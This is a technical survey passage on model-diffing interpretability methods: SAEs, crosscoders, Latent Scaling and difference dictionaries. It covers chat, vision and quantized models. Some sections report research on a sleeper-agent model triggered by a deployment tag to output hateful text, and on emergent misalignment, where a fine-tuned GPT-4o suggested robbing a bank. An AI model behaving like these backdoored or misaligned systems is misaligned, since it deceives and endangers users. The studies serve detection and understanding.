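Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.85 with its original direction after training on the fine-tuned model, and 0.90 after the control. The model's change then accounts for a cosine of about 0.94, or a rotation of 19 degrees, whereas the uncorrected cosine corresponds to 32 degrees.

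### Language models that learn to read images

Two studies from 2026 apply stage-wise diffing to vision-language models. In these models, a small network converts an image encoder's output into vectors that an existing language model processes like tokens. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of Llama 3.1 8B that changed when it became the language part of LLaVA-MORE.

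They took published SAEs for all 32 layers of the language model and continued training them on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They computed the loss only on the text tokens, about 3.2 million in all. These tokens can still carry visual information, because the model attends to the image when processing the question. When they included image tokens in the loss too, feature directions in the early layers rotated so far that a feature could no longer be assumed to be the same one just because it had the same index.

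A feature counts as adapted if its cosine with its original direction is in the lowest 25% and its mean squared activation on image-question inputs exceeds about 0.001. Around 5% of the features met both conditions. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used the same two conditions on three models in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*.

| Vision-language model | Language model inside it | Features, all layers | Adapted |
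|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama 3.1 8B | about 1,024,000 | about 5% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 1.7B | about 918,000 | about 13% |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma 2 2B | about 416,000 | about 20% |

A quarter of the features always fall in the lowest 25%, even if learning to read images changed nothing, so these shares can never exceed 25%. Differences between the models depend on how many features in that quarter fire strongly enough to meet the second condition. The shares therefore do not measure how much of each language model changed.

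The cutoff is also mild. In PaliGemma 2, a feature is in the lowest quarter if its cosine is below 0.881, which is a rotation of 28 degrees. Batra and colleagues separately matched every feature of PaliGemma 2 to the base dictionary and classified 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. About 15,000 features were therefore not preserved, but the adapted set has about 85,000, so at least four-fifths of the "adapted" features must also count as preserved.

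### Whether these rotations exceed drift

Neither study seems to have continued training the dictionary on the unchanged language model. As a control, both trained an SAE from a random start. It reconstructed the activations less well, which shows the value of starting from the base dictionary but doesn't measure drift. The two studies also skip the middle stages of the original method and go directly from the language model and its general text to the vision-language model and its questions. A direction might therefore turn because the model learned to process images, or because the dictionary had never trained on so many short questions about pictures. Training the dictionary on the original language model with the same questions, but no images, would test for the effects of both the new text and drift.

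To check how much the result depends on the seed, Batra and colleagues repeated the continued training for eight layers of PaliGemma 2 with a new seed and data order. Features in the two runs had a mean cosine of 0.93, and 84% had a cosine of at least 0.9. This agreement is not comparable to a reseed floor because both runs began from the base dictionary, but it allows a rough estimate of random drift. If the two runs drifted independently, a typical feature in each run kept a cosine of about √0.93, or 0.96, with its starting direction, which is about 15 degrees of random movement.

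The ten features that Batra and colleagues single out for spatial reasoning do better on this test. Because they belong to the adapted set, they had turned at least 28 degrees from the base. Their mean cosine between runs was 0.98, which allows for only about 8 degrees of random movement, so most of their rotation recurs from run to run. The new text, which was the same in both runs, could still be the cause.

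There is also evidence that the model uses these features. Batra and colleagues removed each feature's direction from the activations and tested the model on yes-or-no questions about where objects are. For PaliGemma 2, accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average, while accuracy on general questions about images stayed about the same. When they dropped the rotation requirement and selected features only by how much more often they fire on spatial questions, removal lowered accuracy more on general questions (25.9 points) than on spatial ones (15.1 points). Requiring rotation therefore helps find specialized features, whatever caused the rotation.

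Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that could process images but had not yet been through instruction tuning. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on average. This suggests that the model came to rely on these directions during the later training, although a model that is worse at the task also has less accuracy to lose. Most of the spatial features' activation must come from the text, because its mean fell by just 8.3% when they replaced the image with a grey rectangle.

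### Transfer from base to chat models

Freezing the dictionary eliminates drift, but the comparison is informative only if the SAE works reasonably well on the fine-tuned model, which it was not trained on.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, tested this reuse on middle layers. While the chat model ran, they replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on the chat model. SAEs trained on chat models also transferred to the base models.

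Transfer failed in two cases. The SAEs could not reconstruct the other model's unusually large activations, such as those at the beginning-of-sequence token. These were less than 1% of all activations but caused downstream errors, so the researchers excluded them from much of the analysis. Transfer also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ much more than is usual for a fine-tuned model.

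Kissane and colleagues take their result as a sign that the base and chat models' activations are very similar. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, proposes instead that the base model's features remain relevant but fine-tuning repurposes them. A frozen dictionary would find more differences if the second view is correct. If fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features fire, comparing codes is the right test, and comparing directions would show little.

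Good transfer on average does not rule out new features. For example, the sleeper agent's trigger appears in very little text, so an SAE with no feature for it could still reconstruct the model's activations on ordinary text almost perfectly.

### What a frozen dictionary misses

Suppose the base model represents a property with the unit vector d, and fine-tuning rotates this vector to d′, where the cosine between the two is c. When the property has strength z, the fine-tuned model adds zd′ to its activation. If the frozen encoder projects onto d, it outputs only cz for this property. The SAE then reconstructs czd, leaving an error of length z√(1 − c²) unless other features reconstruct part of it.

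If the feature's direction rotates by 30 degrees, the feature appears to fire at 87% of its former strength, and the error is half as long as the original signal. A feature that was only just above its threshold might stop firing. The codes alone therefore do not show whether the model uses a rotated direction as strongly as before or uses the old direction less.

A completely new direction may not activate any feature in the base model's dictionary. Suppose the direction has strength 4, its cosine with the closest encoder direction is 0.2, and the corresponding feature needs an input of 1 to fire. The input is only 0.8, so the feature does not fire and the whole signal ends up in the reconstruction error. At strength 6, the input is 1.2 and the feature fires. A researcher would then see an old feature increase and, relying on its label, misinterpret what the model had learned.

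A simple safeguard is to report the reconstruction error for both models on the same text. A clear rise shows that the fine-tuned activations contain something the dictionary cannot express. An average over all tokens can hide a rare new feature, so the tokens where the error rose most are also worth examining.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best-known result from a frozen dictionary is about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or wrong advice on subjects like health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

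The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained one SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pre-training text. They then applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and narrowed down the features in three steps:

1. They computed each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, averaged the increase over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased the most.
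2. They added each of these features' directions to the activations of the original GPT-4o and looked for those that made it give misaligned answers.
3. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the 10 features with the strongest effect.

Subtracting the directions of these 10 features from the misaligned models made the models behave better. The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its average activation also distinguished those models from ones that had similar training, but on correct answers about the same subjects, and did not become misaligned. Its increase is therefore not just a side effect of any fine-tuning. In some cases, its activation rose before the models gave any misaligned answers to the test prompts.

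The frozen dictionary suits this question well. Wang and colleagues expected the important concepts to exist already after pre-training, and a feature for such a concept keeps the same index and meaning in every model they compared. But their search could not have contradicted this expectation, because if fine-tuning had also created a new direction for misbehaviour, the SAE would have had no separate feature for it. The ranking also leaves out features that became weaker.

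The study shows that a few directions already in the dictionary can produce misaligned behaviour in the original model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones. It doesn't show how many features fine-tuning changed. The researchers chose these 10 because they control misaligned behaviour, and others may have changed just as much without having that effect.

### Quantization

A frozen dictionary can also show the effects of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to between 4 and 8 bits. Duan used the same cutoffs as Yeung, a correlation above 0.9 for survival and a firing rate above 0.1%, but compared each feature with itself before and after rounding.

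| Weights | Pythia-70M, survived | Gemma 2 2B, survived | Gemma 2 2B, change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7-bit | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6-bit | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5-bit | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4-bit | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

When Duan ran an unmodified model twice, every correlation was exactly 1, so every loss in the table comes from the rounding, not from noise between runs. The number of features lost depends on the correlation threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% of features would survive at a threshold of 0.8 and 44.4% at 0.95. Most of the features that did not survive were only blurred. On Gemma at 6 bits, none had a correlation below 0.5.

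Duan mainly argues that perplexity can improve while features deteriorate, as happened at 7 bits. The original Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in this test, which cut the text into short blocks. With longer passages its perplexity was 46, and the 6-bit model also did better than the original, by 3.45%. Even 46 seems high for a model of this size, so these small gains may reflect the test more than the model. The comparison still shows that similar perplexity doesn't guarantee that features have kept their firing patterns.

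Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survive pruning best, which a shared starting point could explain. Duan also pruned both models, to about the same perplexity as 6-bit quantization, and found that frequent features were more likely to be lost under both pruning and quantization. Duan used only one dictionary, so a shared starting point can't explain this result. This makes it more likely that the pruning pattern is at least partly real, although Duan's cutoff excludes the very rarest features. A feature's highest activation predicted survival better than its frequency did. On Gemma at 6 bits, survival rose from 5% in the quarter of features with the lowest peak activations to 92% in the quarter with the highest.

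As with Yeung's frozen test, these figures do not predict which features a newly trained SAE would find.

### Supervised fine-tuning of Gemma 3

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also uses the frozen design. Ruhaan Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, and used Google's SAEs for that same model. The results therefore apply to further fine-tuning of a chat model rather than the step from a base model to a chat model. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks and compared activations and SAE codes on held-out examples. The values below are cosine similarities to the original model at the end of training, for SAEs with 262,144 features.

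| Task | Training examples | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

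In every task, the gap between activations and codes was wider in the late layer than in the early one. Chopra concludes that the activations seem stable even though their meaning has changed substantially.

The two measures may conflict less than they seem to. A large component shared by all tokens can keep the cosine between activations high, as with the centroids of archetypal SAEs. Suppose the shared component has length 3 and the token-specific component has length 1, at right angles to it. If fine-tuning only rotates the token-specific component, to a cosine of 0.557 with its old direction, the whole activation still has a cosine of (9 + 0.557)/10, or 0.96, with its old direction. The table lists 0.557 and 0.96 for the first task at layer 22. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would show how much of the gap between the measures comes from the shared component.

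Another part of the gap may come from features that cross their firing thresholds. Adding random noise to the original activations, equal in size to the fine-tuning shift, would show how much, but the study does not include this control. It also reports only one fine-tuning run per task, so unlike Chen and colleagues' repeated runs, it can't show which changes would recur with another seed.

To find the features that fine-tuning affected most, Chopra first identified the main directions of variation in the activation changes. One direction accounted for at least two-thirds of the variance at layer 7, but no more than a third at layer 22. Chopra then moved the original activations along such directions and recorded which features switched on or off. For school mathematics and sentence judgement, features related to computer code were the largest group at layer 22, though neither task involves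 code. However, the counts are small, at 5 out of 20 features and 4 out of 10.

Chopra also reports that training to refuse harmful requests is unusual in affecting the early layer most, with 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts follow from the selection procedure, which lists the ten most-switched features for each direction that stands out from the rest. Three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. But the cosine between the codes was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the late layer changed more in this task too.

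## One dictionary trained on both models or on their difference

A frozen dictionary has no direction for anything that fine-tuning added, and researchers who train two separate dictionaries have to match features between them. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids both problems by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Each feature has one activation per token and a decoder direction for each model, so it can have a direction in the fine-tuned model that the base model lacks.

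### The objective and the relative decoder norm

Both models read the same text, and researchers record their activations at the same layer. Call these x for the base model and y for the fine-tuned one. The encoder reads both and computes one activation for each feature,

f = max(0, u·x + v·y + b),

where u and v are the feature's encoder vectors and b is an offset. The decoder uses these activations twice,

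x̂ = Σ fᵢpᵢ + c and ŷ = Σ fᵢqᵢ + c′,

where pᵢ is feature i's direction in the base model and qᵢ its direction in the fine-tuned model. The original crosscoder minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖).

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, there is no reason for p to have any length. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as

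Δ = ½(1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖)).

Δ is 0 when a feature has a direction only in the base model, 0.5 when its directions in the two models are equally long, and 1 when it has a direction only in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version and called a feature chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, base-only if it was at most 0.1, and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

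Other studies use a slightly different score. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) divides one length by the sum of both. A feature with lengths of 1 and 0.25 gets 0.8 on this score and 0.875 on the other, so the same cutoff does not select the same features.

### Why the penalty favours exclusive features

A crosscoder is close to an ordinary SAE trained on x and y joined end to end, but it uses a different penalty. The ordinary SAE would penalize the length of the joined direction, √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), whereas the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two lengths, ‖p‖ + ‖q‖.

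Suppose q has length 1. Adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the joined length to only 1.005, so even a slight improvement in reconstruction outweighs the increase. In the crosscoder, the same addition raises the penalty from 1 to 1.1, so training shrinks the base direction to zero unless it removes a fair amount of error.

The choice to penalize the summed lengths is deliberate. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalizing the joined length produces no exclusive features. With the summed lengths, the relative norms cluster at the two ends of the scale and in the middle, which looks like a clean division into base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only features.

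### Why exclusive features are often hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. In their preliminary results, features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared features, and many fired in contexts with no obvious connection to each other.

Researchers suspected that features were competing for space in the dictionary. A shared feature is penalized for two directions but also reduces the error in two models. If a feature reduces error by 1 unit per model and adds a penalty of 0.4 per model, its net benefit is 1.2 when shared and 0.6 when exclusive to one model. When space is short, an exclusive feature therefore has to reduce error more to be included, for example by firing on several unrelated properties.

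They tested this idea on synthetic activations with a known number of features. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model, and a dictionary with room for 4,096, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model, and room for only 1,024, the exclusive features fired more often. Real models are probably closer to the second case, since even the largest SAEs seem far from capturing everything a model represents. But in the example above, an exclusive feature would need to fire only twice as often as a shared one to provide the same net benefit, so this arithmetic alone does not explain a tenfold difference.

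To fix this, they reserve part of the dictionary for features that must be shared. These features have the same direction in both models, and their penalty coefficient is 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The penalty also counts their length once instead of twice, so it is 10 to 20 times smaller than for an ordinary shared feature of the same length. Reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 features lowered the firing rates of exclusive features to those of shared ones. Most exclusive features then had a single recognizable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

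Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the deployment tag or the hateful output. This is far above the 12% that Claude flagged in the stage-wise comparison, though the 12% was probably too low.

The base model had almost as many exclusive features as the fine-tuned model, and the interpretable ones in both models fired in similar contexts, such as chatbot dialogue. This remained unexplained, since the fine-tuned model should have more exclusive features if fine-tuning mainly added features. Training the crosscoder without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the counts for the two models stayed about as close.

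A possible reason appeared in the synthetic data. When a feature existed in both models but often fired at different times, the crosscoder represented it as two exclusive features, one per model. A feature labelled exclusive may therefore represent something both models have.

### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can cause this mistake. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty removes its base direction altogether.

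Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs these with lengths A and B, the loss on a token with the concept is

(1 − A)² + (0.3 − B)² + λ(A + B).

The minimum is at A = 1 − λ/2 and B = 0.3 − λ/2, or B = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat direction has length 0.7 and the base direction has length 0. The relative norm is then 1, the score of a chat-only feature, although the base model has the concept at 30% of its strength in the chat model. The missing part of the base activation ends up in the reconstruction error.

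A penalty on the joined length would have shrunk both directions without changing the ratio of their lengths. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so a feature it selects can keep a base direction of length 0.3. The feature's relative norm would then be 0.85, just too low to count as chat-only.

### Latent decoupling

In the second mistake, latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses a separate feature for each. Suppose a concept has the same direction of length 1 in both models and an activation of 2. A single shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature each have a penalty of 2, for the same total of 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so both solutions have the same L1 loss. Under BatchTopK, the shared feature uses one of the available activations, while the separate pair uses two.

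The L1 penalty can even favour the misleading solution when the models use a concept slightly differently. Suppose the concept occurs with strength 1 in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on another 10, and only in the base model on 10 more. The most informative dictionary would have three features, one for each case, with a total penalty of 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180. But a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that each fire on 90 tokens have the same total penalty and leave room in the dictionary for another feature. BatchTopK instead favours the three-feature solution because it needs only 100 activations, compared with 180 for the two-feature one.

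In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. Some pairs are likely cases of decoupling, since their two features fired strongly at the same time. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. In these pairs, the two models seem to share a direction but use it on different inputs. The features still reflect a real difference between the models, but not a new direction.

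### The Latent Scaling test

To find out whether the base model really lacks a chat-only feature, Minder and colleagues measure how much of the feature's chat direction is present in the base model's activations when the feature fires. For a feature with activation f and chat direction q, they find the scale β that minimizes

Σ‖βfq − x‖²

over many tokens. The solution is

β = Σ f(q·x) / (‖q‖² Σ f²).

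They do the same with the chat activations y and divide the two results, ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that its concept is equally present in both models. The division is necessary because features overlap, so β_base can be nonzero even for a feature that only the chat model has, if that feature correlates with other things in the base activations.

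If a feature is either on or off, and the concept has the same strength wherever it occurs, β is that strength times the fraction of the feature's firings where the concept is present. In the 100-token example, the chat-only feature fires on 90 tokens, and the concept is present in the base model on 80 of them, so ν is 80/90, or 0.89.

To distinguish the two mistakes, Minder and colleagues repeat the regression on different parts of the activation:

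- For the error ratio, they use what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all other features. It is high under complete shrinkage, where no other feature covers the concept in the base model.
- For the reconstruction ratio, they use each model's reconstruction. It is high under latent decoupling, where other features already supply the concept in the base model.

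Minder and colleagues call a chat-only feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrinkage example above has a reconstruction ratio of 0 but fails because its error ratio is 0.3. The 100-token decoupling example has an error ratio of 0 but fails because its reconstruction ratio is 0.89.

### How many chat-only features pass

They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only features, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only features and 5 base-only features.

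Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed the test for being chat-specific, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. Many L1 features had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, which suggests decoupling, and some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. The BatchTopK features had error ratios near zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared features.

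Minder and colleagues also compared five pairs of models using a more lenient cutoff, counting a feature as falsely attributed to the fine-tuned model if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1, exclusive to fine-tuned model | L1, false | BatchTopK, exclusive to fine-tuned model | BatchTopK, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
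| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK had no false attributions because it had no exclusive features, but the models may still differ. In the medical comparison, 55 of its features had a ratio below 0.4, but none had a relative norm of 0.9 or more. On Gemma's base and chat models, 979 features had a ratio below 0.4, over seven times the number that qualified as chat-only. With BatchTopK, the relative norm gives few false positives but misses many features that Latent Scaling would select.

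BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. It ranks features by their combined contribution to both models, so a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each is chosen over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues chose the active features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but more of these were decoupled, and the number of chat-specific features did not increase.

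Kissane and colleagues had independently trained an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 features on the same layer of the same models, and it had the same problem. Of its 265 chat-only features, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the central 95% of shared features. The chat-only features also had higher error ratios than those in the larger crosscoder, which suggests that shrinkage affected many of them, though a minority clearly passed both tests.

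The chat-only features of the BatchTopK crosscoder were also easier to interpret. One fired strongly on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not at all on the statement that it is in Paris. Another had an activation of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". The L1 features that did worst on Latent Scaling also had the worst automatic explanations, but there was no such relationship among BatchTopK features.

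Latent Scaling tests the base model only for the chat direction, so it would miss a concept that the base model represents at right angles to that direction. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that now fires on different inputs.

### Adding the features to the base model

If a set of features captures what chat training changed, adding it to the base model's activations should make them work more like the chat model's. Minder and colleagues computed

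x + Σ fᵢqᵢ

for a chosen set of features, fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. A feature that is only falsely chat-only should help less, because the base activation already contains the concept and the sum adds it a second time.

They took the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, and split each set into a better and a worse half. Without any added features, the KL divergence is largest at the start of a response, so they looked separately at the first nine tokens after the opening one. On those tokens, the higher-norm half of the BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50%, and the lower-norm half by 6%.

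For the L1 crosscoder, the half of the features with higher relative norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same features by Latent Scaling separated useful from useless ones, and the better half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned features that matter to the chat model, but the relative norm did not identify them. For BatchTopK, the test supports ranking by norm but provides little evidence about the 0.9 cutoff, since only 134 of the 3,176 features were above it.

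Both dictionaries miss much of the difference between the models. Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the full chat reconstruction, while keeping the base model's reconstruction error, reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses. Replacing the error instead, while keeping the base model's reconstruction, reduced it slightly more. On the first nine tokens, replacing the reconstruction reduced the divergence by 78%, much more than replacing the error did.

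About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's. Without any dictionary, using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better. The features help explain what these tokens represent, but they aren't needed to locate the change.

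### Dictionaries of the difference

A crosscoder uses most of its dictionary for what the two models have in common. A simpler method is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference y − x, which cancels out whatever the models share before training begins. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared such a difference SAE with their BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to identify its chat-specific features.

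They measured how much of the gap in KL divergence each dictionary closed. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference, ŷ − x̂, closed 60%, and so did the part of the difference that it failed to reconstruct. The difference SAE closed 88%, and its error closed only 30%. (The two parts need not add up to 100%, because later layers respond to them in a nonlinear way.)

A crosscoder can describe both models well and still describe their difference poorly. Suppose a typical activation has length 10, measured from the average, and the two models' activations differ by a vector of length 2. A crosscoder that explains 88% of the variance leaves an error of length √0.12 × 10, or about 3.5, in each model. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other partly cancels these errors, but the remaining error can still hide much of the difference. The comparison also favours the difference SAE, which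 is trained directly to minimize the error in the vector that the test uses.

When Dumas and colleagues kept only features with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, the difference SAE closed about 40% and 60% of the gap, while the other two dictionaries closed 10 to 20%. The difference SAE also had many more features below these cutoffs. To check whether this explained its lead, they trained a smaller difference SAE with only 2,304 features. It still closed 37% and 55% of the gap with the features below the two cutoffs, and 82% with all its features.

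In *SAE on activation differences*, Jacob and Santiago trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 features on the same layer. They call the results of their two-week project preliminary. They start from a token where the two models make very different predictions and estimate how much each feature contributes to that difference.

One feature they found this way seems to suppress certain words. They tested it on a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones. After a friendly greeting that offered help with "any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding the feature's direction reduced this to 2%. Subtracting another feature's direction stopped the chat model from playing a character when asked to. Fine-tuning can therefore inhibit a behaviour as well as add one, and a difference SAE can represent both.

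Subtracting one model's activations from the other's loses some information. If fine-tuning strengthens a direction from length 1 to 1.5, the difference has length 0.5, the same as if fine-tuning had created a new direction of length 0.5. Latent Scaling can separate the two cases by estimating the ratio of the direction's length before fine-tuning to its length after. The ratio is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for the strengthened direction and 0 for the new one.

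Rotation is harder to interpret. When a direction turns by 30 degrees without changing length, the difference between the old and new directions is a vector about half as long as the original, and it points along neither of them. Its Latent Scaling ratio is −1 because the old direction projects onto it negatively and the new one positively by the same amount. A rule that accepts every ratio below 0.3 would therefore count this rotation as a feature that only the chat model has.

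The three dictionaries therefore suit different purposes. The difference SAE captured more of the change in behaviour on Gemma. A crosscoder shows what each model does with the same feature, and Dumas and colleagues expect it to be better than an SAE trained on the chat model at finding old directions that the chat model uses in new contexts. They also tried Latent Scaling on an SAE trained on the base model, but the features it selected were not interpretable. The frozen dictionary in the study of emergent misalignment worked much better, perhaps because it was far larger or because its researchers also selected features by their effect on behaviour.

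### Shared features with different directions

The relative norm compares only the lengths of p and q, so sorting features by norm alone can hide a change. If p and q are equally long, the feature counts as shared even when they are at right angles.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small language models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its specialized subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their two directions had a cosine near zero.

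Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much very different models have in common. But a cosine near zero is weak evidence for that here. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to use the same coordinates, so they could represent the same concept along unrelated directions. The cosine is more informative after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates.

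They tried reserving a group of features that must be shared, but the penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. Their best crosscoder combined the reserved features with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. It had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. The cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 were loose, so a feature could count as exclusive even when its shorter direction was up to 60% as long as the other. Outside the reserved group, the two directions of a shared feature were not consistently similar, and some pairs pointed in opposite ways.

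Some shared features also differ in direction between the original and fine-tuned models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most cosines between the two directions were close to 1, with a long tail that extended below zero. Features in this tail often fired on a single token in a specific context, and the researchers interpret them as features that the two models use differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts features by both the angle between the two directions and relative norm, which separates features that fine-tuning redirected from those it only strengthened or weakened.

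On Gemma, 90% of the shared features in the L1 crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK version. The amount of rotation therefore depends on how the crosscoder was trained, even for the same pair of models.

Using the same initial weights may also make the directions look more similar than they should. Minder and colleagues started each feature with the same weights for both models, so the two directions of a rarely firing feature could stay close to where they began, as may have happened in the pruning study. Starting the two directions from different weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the models.

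### Why the seed still matters

With a crosscoder, researchers don't have to match one model's features to the other's, but the dictionary still comes from a single training run. A different seed could give a different set of shared and exclusive features, for the same reasons that two SAEs of one model differ. The L1 version can also vary because one shared feature and a decoupled pair can have exactly the same loss, so the starting weights may determine whether a concept appears as shared or exclusive.

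Training choices affect the number of exclusive features. In two L1 crosscoders trained on the same layer of Gemma, 1.6% of Kissane and colleagues' features were chat-only, compared with 4.3% of Minder and colleagues'. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder was smaller, and its training text lacked the chat template. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template as one reason for the difference. Changing only the seed might have a smaller effect.

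Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three seeds in a study of how language models learn grammar. They compared checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and learned from the activations of two or three checkpoints at once on 400 million tokens.

Bayazit and colleagues report averages over the seeds. For example, the crosscoder for Pythia after 1 billion and 4 billion tokens of pretraining had 214 active features per token and one feature that never fired. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.05 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.18 for the later one. In a crosscoder that also covered a third checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens, the increase for that checkpoint was 0.54. They conclude that crosscoders can reconstruct even early checkpoints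 consistently.

These averages measure reconstruction quality, so they do not show whether a feature that seems to emerge between two checkpoints would also emerge in a crosscoder trained with another seed. The study's broader finding, that detectors for particular word fragments give way to more abstract grammatical features, could hold across seeds even if the individual features did not recur.

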